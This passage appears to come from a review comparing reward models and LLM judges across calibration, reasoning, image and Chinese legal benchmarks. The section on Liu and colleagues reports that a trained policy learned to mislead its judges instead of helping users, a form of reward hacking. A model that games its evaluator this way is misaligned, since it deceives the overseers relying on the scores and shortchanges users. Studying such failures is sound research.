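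Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest in Focus and Safety and weakest in Math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence follows quality better in Focus because an answer can be more or less on topic, whereas a small slip makes a calculation completely wrong. Math and precise instruction following are also the smallest of the five domains, which makes their correlations noisier.

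Rescaling a reward model's scores can change its calibration without changing its accuracy. Doubling the four scores above to 4, 2, 0 and 0 leaves their order unchanged but raises the first answer's probability from 61% to 85%. Developers can therefore often repair poor calibration by rescaling. Nandakishore did this for CLM, a model that picks answers by comparing numerical representations of the text. Its calibration error on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.40 to 0.06, but its accuracy stayed at 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Low calibration error alone does not make a scorer useful, and nobody has yet shown that better-calibrated reward models train better policies.

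### Reward models that reason before they judge

A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before its verdict, as a general-purpose judge can, but its developers have trained it to reach verdicts that match preference labels.

Reasoning seems to help only when the model is large enough. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that RM-R1 reasoning models with more than 14 billion parameters beat standard reward models on the average of three benchmarks. The smaller reasoning model JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3%, far below the 78.8% of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a standard model. Good data can matter as much as reasoning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the reasoning model J1-Llama-70B scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 60.0% on JudgeBench, while Skywork's standard 8B model, built on Qwen3, scored 82.6% and 73.4%.

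These models differ in size, data and method all at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a more controlled comparison at Meta and Yale. They took a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some gave a score at once. Others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning and then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrank with the squared error:

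$$\text{reward} = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here s is the standard's score, ŝ is the prediction, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A prediction off by 3 gets 72/81, or about 0.89.

Before this training, the Qwen3 models generally agreed better with the standard when they reasoned. Afterwards, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models on 738 held-out answers was much smaller. Based on that test alone, someone would have had little reason to spend the extra compute on reasoning.

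When policies were trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first, their reward kept rising, but their ratings from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, even with a 14B judge. A policy trained with a 4B judge that reasoned first got very high ratings from gpt-oss-120b.

When Liu and colleagues read that policy's answers, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of helping the user. The same tactic also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. So reasoning made the small judge a closer copy of the large one, including its weaknesses. The experiment cannot show which kind of judge would lead to answers that people prefer, because the standard was a language model.

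Imitating the large model's reasoning was essential, since reinforcement learning alone did not give the same result. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute, and in these runs they occupied as many computers as training the policy did.

### Judging images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to tasks that involve images. Meta released the benchmark in December 2025. It has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from a description, editing an image, writing text that includes images, and solving visual problems.

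| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open weights) | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3 |

On individual tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 66% and 75%. Hu and colleagues contrast this with agreement of more than 90% among people, but the way they chose the pairs exaggerates the gap. For the first three tasks, they discarded pairs on which nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost all agreed. They then discarded pairs on which three annotators differed widely or had no clear preference, which removed about half. Together, these filters selected pairs that were hard for models and easy for people. Gemini 3 Pro was not one of the nine, which may have helped it a little.

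The benchmark also shows how much training improves the same underlying model. On judging edits to a single image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.8%, and EditReward, a reward model built on it, scored 67.2%. The newer and larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 66.4% with no training for the task, and GPT-5 scored 74.3%. For images made from descriptions, training raised the 7B model's score by a similar 9 points to 59.8%, which was still below Qwen3-VL-32B's 64.1%. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of the trained models learned from the output of older image generators and judge newer images less well.

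The general models also had faults. In the visual problems, some pairs contained one answer with images and one in plain text. GPT-5 chose the better answer in about 88% of these pairs when that answer had images, but in only 39% when it was plain text.

Hu and colleagues also had each of seven judges pick the best of eight outputs. The judges' benchmark accuracy correlated with the quality of their picks at more than 0.8 on every task, although with seven judges a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97.

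Judges trained for the task have since caught up with general models. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge trained with reinforcement learning that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. By March 2026 it had the best published result on this benchmark, above far larger general models. Newer general models do not always score higher than older ones. On the images made from descriptions, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 67.5% for GPT-5.4, slightly below the 70.5% that Hu and colleagues measured for GPT-5. The difference is small enough to be due to chance or the prompt.

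### Judging legal answers

Most trained reward models learn from general conversation, so a specialised field is a good test of transfer. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) provides one, with 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote the scoring criteria, a program or a commercial language model applied them, and a person then checked each pair. Judges saw every pair in both orders.

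| Scorer | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Judge | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Reasoning reward model | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 74.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Judge | 67.4 |

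The Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 scored below GPT-4o on this test. Skywork's model built on Qwen3-8B had trailed it by almost 6 points on RewardBench 2 but led it by 7 here. Skywork's training added about 3 points to each underlying model, while the choice of underlying model made a difference of 7 or 8 points. As in Meta's 2023 test, the trained models lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar material.

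The general models' lead may be somewhat overstated. Strong commercial models wrote many of the chosen answers, and medium-sized models wrote more of the rejected ones, so a judge that recognises the style of a strong model has an advantage. A commercial model also supplied some of the scores behind the labels. In a second check, covering 5% of the pairs, two people agreed on about 84% of the pairs where neither declared a tie. That figure comes from fewer than 70 pairs, too few to tell whether Claude's 86.9% is near the maximum achievable.

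Turning on a model's reasoning mode made little difference. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 0.7 points and Qwen3-4B's by 1.7, and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.9. Giving the judge a reference answer helped much more, raising Claude's score to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost equal to Claude's score without a reference.

### Why GPT-4 is now a historical baseline

GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored within a point of each other on the first RewardBench, so GPT-4o's later results are a fair guide to how GPT-4 would do. The table compares those later results with those of the best newer general model and the best trained scorer in the comparisons above. One row comes from *LigBench* (2026), where models predicted which of two research papers reviewers had rated higher.

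| Test | GPT-4o | Best general model | Best trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 64.9 | 79.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, image editing | 65.0 | 74.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 67.2 (EditReward, single images only) |
| LigBench, paper ratings | 54.9 | 82.0 (GPT-5) | 75.5 (a trained Qwen2.5-14B) |
| LegalRewardBench | 74.6 | 86.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 78.3 (Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM) |

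GPT-4o trails the best general model by 10 to 27 points in every row, and also trails the best trained scorer. On the paper ratings, it is barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the newest image models, although many benchmarks still use it as their judge.

It also remains a common point of comparison. *RightDiff* (November 2026), a paper on a new kind of reasoning reward model, uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, to represent general-purpose judges. Including them lets readers compare new results with old ones, but a reward model that beats them may still lose to a current general model with a simple prompt.
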